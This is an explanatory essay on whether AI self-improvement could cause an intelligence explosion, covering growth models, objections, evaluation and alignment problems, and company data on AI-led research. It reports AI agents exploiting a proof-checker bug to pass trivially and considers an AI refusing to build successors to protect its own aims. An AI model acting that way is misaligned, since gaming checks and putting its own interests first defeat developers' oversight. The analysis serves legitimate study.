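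The choice of scale can also decide whether the argument works. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines that scored 100, 110, 121 and 133.1 score about 2, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124. Each is now only about 2% more intelligent than the last, and the percentage shrinks slightly every time, so the proportionality thesis is false by this measure. Chalmers admits that rescaling can have this effect, and answers that the measure has to agree reasonably well with our intuitions about intelligence. But people's intuitions about machines far more intelligent than themselves may not be very reliable.

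His better answer is that the argument doesn't need a measure of general intelligence, only some ability that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability. Programming might be one, since better programmers may be able to write programs that are better at programming. If scientific reasoning improves along with programming, this process will improve it too.

This version is easier to test, because people can measure programming, but it depends on different abilities improving together. A chain of systems might get better at programming and hardly any better at settling disputes. Chalmers replies that a system can lack an ability and still build another system that has it. For example, a brilliant programmer with no social skills might write a program that has them. That could happen, but people would first have to find out what to program, or how to score the program's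 social skills.

### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis only briefly. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains will continue through many generations. Thorstad adds that using it as evidence confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

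Thorstad's main target is the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth usually ends. His example is a 1960 model that extended the trend in world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

Thorstad expects good ideas about AI to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years or so, but the research effort this required rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not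 from the people working on it.

Other objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up only the parts of a program that take nine-tenths of its running time, the program will never run more than ten times faster. Research has slow parts too, such as mining materials and building chip factories. Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and packing more of them together risks overheating the chip.

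Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The largest chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear improvements.

This last argument depends on the scale as well. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead gives a player expected odds of about ten to one against an opponent, and an 800-point lead gives odds of a hundred to one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad can fairly say that defenders of an explosion have to choose a measure and show that it grows as they claim, but we can't tell whether growth was impressive just from the fact that it was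 linear.

Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained accelerating growth is a strong assumption. They don't reply to him directly, but they answer the general argument that research gets harder. Training eighteen times as many human researchers takes decades, but once an AI can do a researcher's work, a company could run eighteen times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones. They also estimate that better chips, greater spending and more efficient programs together increase effective computing power about tenfold each year. At that rate, running eighteen times as many AI researchers would take a little over a year, if all the growth went to them.

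This reply is consistent with Thorstad's argument. Ideas may get harder to find while the number of researchers grows even faster, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. The reply also covers only the thinking part of research, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. More researchers can't make an experiment finish sooner. Loosemore and Goertzel suggested in 2011 that a more intelligent experimenter might sometimes find a quicker experiment that answers the same question, but no one can know in advance how often that would work.

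Thorstad's objections count most against a fast explosion. If progress merely slows, a chain could still reach superintelligence after decades. Loosemore and Goertzel say that even a century-long climb to a thousand times the human level would be an explosion of sorts. To show that the chain never reaches superintelligence, a critic has to argue that the gains shrink so quickly that capability levels off too early, as in the example with a ceiling of 122.

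### Industries as designers

Good compared an ultraintelligent machine with individual people, but no individual designs a modern computer. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argued in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist as organisations of people working with computers. Intel, for instance, uses large teams and its own fast chips to design faster chips, which then help design the next ones. Yet Intel has not grown explosively, and Naam says its growth and Google's slowed as the companies got larger.

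The objection also affects Chalmers's extra step. He assumes that the first above-human AI is a better designer than whatever created it. But a company and its suppliers create it, using tools and published research from the rest of the world. A machine more intelligent than any single person could easily be a worse designer than all of them together, in which case it could not build its successor alone.

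Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence allows for this, since it requires a machine to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. They also explain that AGI might match an industry because people can copy it. A company that can run one AGI may soon be able to run thousands or millions. The copies could share information much faster than people, and a single AGI manager could communicate with every worker without layers of middle management.

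But a million copies might be less useful than a million people. Human groups benefit from variety and specialisation, and nobody knows whether copies of one language model, given different instructions, would benefit in the same way. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel. That helps if a job divides into independent pieces, but if every copy misses the same kind of error, adding more copies won't catch it.

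Vinding also objects that even if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, hardware production and energy would soon limit them. They would then have to improve the whole economy, which people and machines are already trying to do.

Naam's example of Intel is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. He measures a company by its revenue, employees or servers, but Intel's chips kept improving exponentially for decades. People also remained a large part of the design process, and faster chips don't make people think faster. Copies of an AGI could replace those people. Vinding is right that factories and power stations would still be obstacles, so the copies would probably speed up software first. The collective objection therefore makes it unlikely that one machine just above the human level would start an explosion alone. It is a weaker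 objection to the claim that a very large number of machines could start one by doing most of the work of an AI company's staff.

### Telling whether a successor is better

In a chain of AI systems, developers need a way to tell which new systems are improvements. If each generation is only 2% better than the last, they need tests that can detect a 2% difference, or they will sometimes keep the worse system.

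Genewein and colleagues call the lack of suitable tests the evaluation problem. The tests must be quick enough to keep up with the systems, cover general ability and still work above the human level. Systems already outgrow tests soon after researchers publish them. Once systems surpass people, human answers are no longer a useful standard, and human judges may be too slow or unable to tell which of two answers is better.

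A system under strong pressure to score well may also find faults in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and others soon copied the method. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. This is worrying because formal proof is supposed to be among the easiest things for a computer to check.

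Checking an answer is often easier than discovering it. Someone who could never have found a proof may be able to follow it, and doctors can test whether a drug works without knowing how it was discovered. Such tests remain useful above the human level, though a drug trial can take years. Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to create new tests, or judging systems by open-ended achievements such as scientific progress. The second option would be harder for systems to outgrow, but results would arrive slowly and irregularly. Neither approach yet provides a general measure.

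#### Proof instead of tests

A mathematical proof that a change is an improvement would avoid some of these problems. In 2003 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. It starts with a quantity to maximise and axioms that describe its hardware, surroundings and code. It searches for a proof that making a particular change now will achieve more of that quantity than continuing to search, and makes the change if it finds one.

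The machine judges each change by its present goal, so a valid proof would show both that the new version is better and that it serves the same aims. But the proof is only as reliable as its axioms, and it is hard to imagine axioms from which a machine could prove that one training method will produce a neural network that is better at biology than another method would.

Self-improvement also has mathematical limits. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may reject a good change because it can't prove the change is good. Such a system also can't prove its own consistency, which makes it hard for a machine to certify a successor that will rely on the same rules of proof. Zhang and colleagues show that no procedure can decide for every possible change whether it is an improvement.

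As a result, practical systems no longer require proof that a change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named partly after the original Gödel machine, tests its changes on outside benchmarks instead (Zhang et al.). Using benchmarks makes progress possible but brings back the evaluation problem.

### Passing on the same aims

A successor could be more capable and still pursue something its makers don't want. Small risks add up over a long chain. If each of 49 generations has a 99% chance of preserving the previous one's aims, the chance that all of them do is about 61%. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and a fast chain would probably need AI to do much of this work.

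*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a trial of this idea. AI agents built from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, retrained another model to reduce one fault at a time. The ten faults included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying prompts designed to get around safety rules. The agents significantly reduced the faults while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

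The improvements also carried over to a benchmark the researchers had held back and to longer conversations in which an auditing tool called Petri tested the model's behaviour. The agents' methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. An agent that had only learned to raise one test score would probably have failed these checks.

The researchers chose these faults partly because public benchmarks already measured them. They contrast these faults with problems that are harder to supervise, such as how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves, or get a model to reveal what it knows. A chain raises those harder problems. Each successor in a chain is also meant to be more capable than the system that builds it, whereas a larger model is not necessarily more capable than the agents that retrain it. The trial is good evidence that AI can repair known faults, but much weaker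 evidence that AI could find and repair an unforeseen fault in a more intelligent system.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks AI should help with alignment research but calls fully automating it "a contradiction in terms", because creating the AI that will do the rest of the research is itself alignment work. It would also be the last such work people did, and the outcome would then depend on whether that system had the right aims. He calls relying on this a "Hail Mary" approach, a last desperate attempt, though better than nothing if developers are going to start the process anyway.

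Conitzer doubts that people could properly check each generation themselves, because the process might move too fast or the questions might become too hard. He compares them with a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already tend to accept such a label, people are unlikely to reject a superhuman AI's argument for an even more capable successor.

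His point about full automation is convincing, but it doesn't rule out every chain. Developers could pause after each generation for as long as they needed to examine it. Pausing would slow them down, which is a serious disadvantage if competitors don't pause too. At some point, even unlimited time might not be enough for people to understand the system. Until then, automated researchers like those in the trial could make the checks more thorough.

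### Whether an AI would agree to build its successor

The same problem might make an AI unwilling to continue the chain. Suppose a system has its own aims and can't ensure that a successor will share them. A more capable successor with different aims could prevent the first system from achieving its aims, so a system that understood this would have a reason not to build one. People who oppose building superintelligence reason in much the same way.

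Chalmers wrote in 2010 that above-human AI might be disinclined to create successors, either because people designed it to be or because it was intelligent enough to see that successors were not in its interests. It might also be able to stop others from creating them.

One reply is that AI systems may not have aims of this kind. A system trained to complete whatever task it receives might build a successor as readily as it does any other task. Chalmers adopts the working assumption that AI systems have values, but concedes that it may be too anthropomorphic. The little evidence available suggests that current systems comply. When Conitzer asked an AI to train the largest language model it could, and then to improve the result, it did both without objecting. But the resulting model was tiny and posed no threat to anything the AI might care about, so the test is weak evidence of how a far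 more capable system would behave.

Another reply is that the system might learn to align its successor. It would then have no reason to refuse to build it, and until then it would have a strong reason to work on alignment. Refusal would delay the chain, perhaps usefully, and would end it only if the alignment problem had no solution.

A single above-human AI that strongly wants to create more capable ones might also be enough to continue the chain, even if all the others refuse. Chalmers thinks this could be right if the willing system comes first. If it comes later, the others may already be able to control it. Developers could also retrain a system that refused, or use a less capable one that didn't, though they might then have to do more of the work themselves.

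Competition may also lead a reluctant system to proceed. Conitzer analyses a simple game in which two parties, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start a self-improving chain. Whoever starts one gains 1, and any chain does expected damage of 1.5 to each party. In one version, a second chain does no further damage, because a catastrophe can happen only once.

| | The other party starts a chain | The other party doesn't |
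|---|---|---|
| You start a chain | you get −0.5 | you get −0.5 |
| You don't | you get −1.5 | you get 0 |

Each party does best by doing what the other does, whether that is holding back or starting. Both would prefer that neither started, but each may start because it expects the other to. Two AI systems deciding whether to build successors could be in the same position, so a system that would refuse if it had no rivals might go ahead if it did.

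Chalmers heard this reasoning from cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, when he asked whether the government might try to prevent the creation of above-human AI. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. He still thought that if an intelligence explosion did not happen, the most likely reason would be that people or machines were unwilling to bring it about.

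## Whether the gains grow or shrink from one system to the next

Chalmers's proportionality thesis implies that the percentage gains in a chain of AI systems won't shrink from one system to the next, but it doesn't give dates. Economists and computer scientists have built growth models to try to estimate them. In these models, better AI speeds up progress by doing more research, while the increasing difficulty of further progress slows it down.

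### The growth equation

Most of the models use some version of one equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines in detail:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ measures how good AI is, the left side is the speed at which $A$ rises, and $k$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $r$, called the returns parameter, determines how much progress speeds up as AI improves.

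If $r$ is exactly 1, doubling $A$ doubles the speed of progress, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Progress still never stops in this equation, so a chain of systems would level off only if it met some further obstacle.

If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely good. People who use the equation generally think it describes part of the climb and then stops being accurate.

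### Where r comes from

Ord derives $r$ from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is its productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. When twice as many researchers work at once, they make less than twice as much progress, because some do the same work and all have to coordinate. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74.

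The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls to about 71% of its former value each time $A$ doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that $A$ is its computational efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Research labour is then computing power times efficiency, or $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

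$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

If computing power stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. When $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, $r$ is above 1, and each gain in efficiency adds more to the research workforce than to the difficulty of the next gain.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $r$ is 1.3. Swapping the two values gives an $r$ of 0.7.

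| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 9.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 1.8 months |
| Ten doublings in total (about 1,000 times better) | 30 years | 10 years | 4 years 8 months |

In the last column, efficiency would reach infinity after about five years and four months. A fairly small change in two hard-to-measure numbers therefore shifts the result from decades to a few years.

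### Generation time

A laboratory has to finish a better AI system and put it to work before that system can help build another. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. The growth equation leaves out this delay and treats progress as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately helped produce the next. This approximation works well enough for the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, because each cycle takes a fraction of a second. A generation of AI may take months, and Ord shows that this changes which kinds of growth are possible.

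Suppose one system takes 12 months to build its successor, and each later system takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 12 months after one generation, 18 after two, 21 after three and 22.5 after four. It never reaches 24, so infinitely many generations fit within 24 months. Even if each generation adds only one point to AI's score, the score passes every finite number by then. Ord takes a similar example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers repeatedly doubling the speed of the computers they ran on. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take four years.

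Now suppose every generation takes 12 months. Only ten generations are complete after ten years, and ten finite gains can't add up to infinity, though they can be enormous. If the score starts at 2 and each generation squares it, the score goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten years it has 309 digits. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the score always remains finite.

Shrinking generation times aren't always enough for a singularity. Suppose the $n$th generation takes $12/n$ months, so that the first five take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. The first hundred generations then take only about five years, but the total time grows without limit as more generations are added, so there is no singularity. Ord proves that a singularity occurs only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

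In the equation with $A^r$, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity in a finite time. Once generations take time, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity becomes the normal case. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that pattern could continue forever without a singularity, though someone using the equation might conclude that one was coming.

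This is a good correction to the mathematics but only mildly reassuring, because a fixed generation time does little to slow a chain whose gains grow as quickly as those in the squaring example. Ord also points out that AI could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve. If it only made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### What stops generations getting shorter

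The time needed to train a new model is the most obvious limit. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts it at about three months for a leading model. Fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and produce a useful number of chips, and new factories take years to build.

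Some self-improvement loops are very short because an AI can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But Ord expects the gains from these rewrites to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that training runs could also get shorter and shorter if better algorithms keep reducing the computing they need. However, if an algorithm halves the computing needed, developers could either halve the length of the next run or train a more capable model in the same time, but not both. Companies that want the most capable model have a reason to choose the second.

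Ord thinks it is very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they stop shrinking and each system is better than the last by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential. For example, a 10% gain every month would make AI about three times as good each year. He therefore expects an intelligence explosion to start at the present exponential pace, accelerate as AI takes over research and shortens the generations, and then settle into a much faster exponential. Eventually, progress would level off as the system approached some limit.

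### Estimates of software returns

Researchers cannot observe $\lambda$ and $\beta$ directly, but they can compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. If efficiency doubles twice while effort doubles once, the returns to research are 2. When progress is steady, the returns equal $\lambda/\beta$. This ratio differs from $r$, but both are above 1 in the same cases. In the example where $r$ is 1.3, the returns are 1.6.

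Forethought collected data on how quickly the computing needed for a given level of AI performance falls. For image recognition, the computing needed for training fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This estimate leaves out improvements added after the initial training. The amount of text a model of a given quality could process per dollar doubled about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper. Forethought settles on a doubling time of six months for the efficiency of language models.

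Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers in the field, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. But those researchers also had more computing power each year. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, counting only researchers overstates their contribution.

Forethought reports a best estimate of 1.2 doublings of software progress for every doubling of thinking effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of software run from 0.8 to 3.5. Forethought thinks there is about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration once AI does all the research. Forethought's range extends so far on both sides of 1, the threshold between shrinking and growing gains, that the data are weak evidence for either.

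### How strong the feedback is now

AI does not yet do all AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the help it already gives is enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. They multiply the strengths of these three links. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs.

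They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points. They put the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For progress to accelerate, a 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

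Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has recently been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds a little under 50% to research effort, compared with the roughly 100% needed in the model.

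The engineers estimated the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Coding is also only part of research, so research as a whole speeds up by less. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The result also depends heavily on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, which counts every stage of building a model and finds that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the present 9% already exceeds. But research inputs may be growing faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is useful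 for showing what companies would need to measure, but it isn't strong evidence that the threshold has not been crossed.

Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration, because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, so there could be a spurt of progress that ends when work that is harder to check becomes the bottleneck. Acceleration might also be limited to the abilities needed to improve algorithms, while the rest of the economy progresses much more slowly.

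### The recursive reproduction number

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other person on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system, and $\sigma$ is how much harder further progress gets. Suppose one more point of ability could raise productivity by 30%, but half of this is lost because people can't review the AI's work quickly enough. If each point also makes research 10% harder, $\chi a / \sigma$ is $0.5 \times 30 / 10 = 1.5$. Because this is above 1, a small extra gain leads to larger gains in later generations. If it were below 1, the effects of the extra gain would die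 away.

If none of the benefit is lost, this is the same comparison as $\lambda/\beta$. Adding $\chi$ is useful because an AI could be an excellent researcher and still contribute little if its ideas had to wait to be tested.

More money and computing power can speed up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$, at least in the simplest version of the model. Fast progress therefore does not prove that AI is driving its own improvement. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast the effect can build up, because a small extra gain can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ per cycle, however much a company spends. If $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year.

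Burtsev also shows that self-amplifying progress may be temporary. As a method approaches its limits, research gets harder and the number falls below 1 again, until someone finds a better method. AI can speed up progress a great deal even if the number never exceeds 1. In a simulation without feedback, getting from AGI to superintelligence took 72 years. With weak feedback that kept the number below 1 throughout, it took 53 years, and with the strongest feedback it took less than six months. These results are illustrations rather than forecasts, because there are no good data for several of the simulation's settings.

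The number can be higher for a whole industry than for any company in it. Suppose two laboratories each have a number of 0.8 from their own work, and each gets another 0.3 from the other's published ideas and tools. Together their number is 1.1, so improvements grow as they pass back and forth, even though neither laboratory could sustain this growth alone.

### Experiments need computing power

AI systems that do AI research may think quickly, but they still have to test their ideas by training models. According to an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If every idea takes a fixed amount of computing to test, a million extra AI researchers could not test more ideas without more machines.

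The problem is less serious if better thinking can replace some experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure in 2025 how far it can, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same machines can run more of them. This is convincing if the experiments stay the same size. But if researchers have to test ideas on models almost as large as the ones they plan to release, the experiments will grow with the models.

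One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that algorithmic progress had made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some of the best ideas may therefore help only when there is a lot of computing power. If so, a chain of AI systems that relied on a fixed number of chips would eventually run out of improvements it could use.

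Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies found algorithms suited to large models because they were building ever larger models. If their computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as university researchers already do. A company could help settle this by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress. It would be cheaper, though less reliable, to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

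More capable AI also brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips to train better AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this loop can sustain acceleration even if better algorithms alone can't. It is likely to be slower than improving algorithms, because companies have to sell the AI, raise the money and build the data centres.

### Chips and factories

Forethought also gives a 75% chance of sustained acceleration if AI does all the research on both software and chip technology, and 90% if robots also build and run the chip factories. Improving hardware as well as software makes acceleration more likely but slower to start. Forethought calls these estimates very rough, and they exclude human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

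If robots can do all the work, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so the returns are already about 1. Any improvement in the robots then raises the returns above 1, unless raw materials get much harder to extract. But the robots would also have to do the mining, transport and construction, and Forethought notes that robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

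If software does start to accelerate alone, it may reach a limit before hardware can catch up. Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient. It assumes that the first AI to match the best human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses to learn, and it allows for a further ten-million-fold gain beyond the human brain, with very wide uncertainty. A trillionfold gain is about 40 doublings, which would take ten years at the recent pace of one every three months, though that pace also depended on extra hardware. If progress accelerated, software would reach the limit sooner. Forethought finds it fairly plausible that software would rapidly improve by a factor of about a thousand, then slow down until chips improve.

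### Ideas getting harder to find

Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold rise in chip research comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. It shows that $\beta$ is above zero, but $r$ is below 1 only if $\beta$ is larger than $\lambda$, which is a stronger claim.

The chip figures actually suggest that the gains would grow. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled just over four times. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1. Forethought reports a similar figure for the computing power a dollar buys. As with Intel, people did much of the research, so this didn't set off an explosion. If AI did the research, better chips would make it possible to run more AI researchers.

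However, the effort in these figures includes equipment and experiments as well as thinking. Forethought expects returns to be lower for thinking alone and to fall as chips approach physical limits.

Genewein and colleagues include spending on new chips in their estimate of how soon a company could run eighteen times as many AI researchers. Even with fixed hardware, their figure of a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would allow that increase in a little over two and a half years. The chip industry took more than four decades to increase its number of researchers by as much.

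Extra researchers are useful only if they keep finding improvements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but almost stopped finding them after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, but they suggest that eighteen copies of the same agent might mostly find the same easy improvements. A more capable model might find harder ones, in which case the quality of AI researchers would matter more than their number.

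### More efficient or more intelligent

In the derivation of $r$, $A$ stands for efficiency. If it rises a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but each may be no more intelligent than before. Ord says this describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Burtsev likewise measures progress by how much it costs AI to complete a fixed set of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues include capability directly, but only as benchmarks measure it.

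Ord considers the efficiency models something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so if that helped more than improving efficiency. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would produce a system good at everything, since progress may stall on tasks where nobody has a good way to score the results.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. A system that gets 99% of tasks right makes one mistake in every hundred tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9% right makes one in every thousand. If the second system stops making mistakes, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, although its accuracy has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has a similar problem. An infinite time horizon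 would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task it tests, but the system might still be bad at learning new skills.

An efficiency explosion could still lead to superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it. A very large number of AI researchers might together meet their standard, even if none was more intelligent than a good human researcher.

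## How much of their successors' development AI systems do today

The growth models depend on how much of AI research AI systems can do. By late 2026 Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code and ran many of its experiments, but people still chose what to research. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed that an AI had built its successor alone. Most of the figures come from the companies, and outsiders have checked few of them.

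### From assistant to independent builder

An AI system can help a person with a task, for instance by drafting a few lines of code, or it can complete a whole task that a person has set. A more capable system could also choose which questions to investigate. A system that could do all of this well enough might build a successor without human help. Ability at one stage doesn't guarantee ability at the next, since someone can be very good at running experiments without knowing which ones are worth running.

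Economists who study automation usually rely on a database of about 1,000 American jobs. Epoch AI found the database's descriptions too broad to track AI research, so it drew up its own list of tasks. According to the website Envisioning, the list has more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. The ratings for each task run from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" by doing most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises.

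Anthropic applied this scale to its own AI research in September 2026. It reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. No area of the research had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would notice a problem, work out what to do, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human help.

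Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a small improvement in Claude could have moved them all to level 4, making the change look larger than it was. The 26% of the work that Claude leads may also account for less than 26% of the progress, because people may have kept the tasks that matter most.

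Conitzer says AI already seems to speed up AI development greatly, although people still have to do some steps. A bootstrapping chain has therefore begun by Genewein and colleagues' definition of recursive self-improvement, but not by Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's figures on code and experiments

All the figures in this table are self-reported, and for two of them Claude also made the judgements.

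| Measure | Figure | How Anthropic got it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code added to its codebase that Claude wrote | over 80% in May 2026 | software that attributes lines to an author |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | count of lines |
| Success rate on the most open-ended coding work | 76% in May 2026 | Claude judged the sessions |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | about 52 times in April 2026 | timed runs |
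| Output with AI compared with output without it | 4 times in March 2026 | median estimate in a poll of 130 research staff |
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Claude rated internal records |

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that can write and run code. Claude's success rate on open-ended work rose by 50 percentage points in six months. In one example Anthropic gives, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer told Claude about the problem and gave it access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take a person two or three days.

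The training-code figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times as fast. The test does show that the newer model is much better at one kind of work, where the goal is clear and a computer can measure success immediately.

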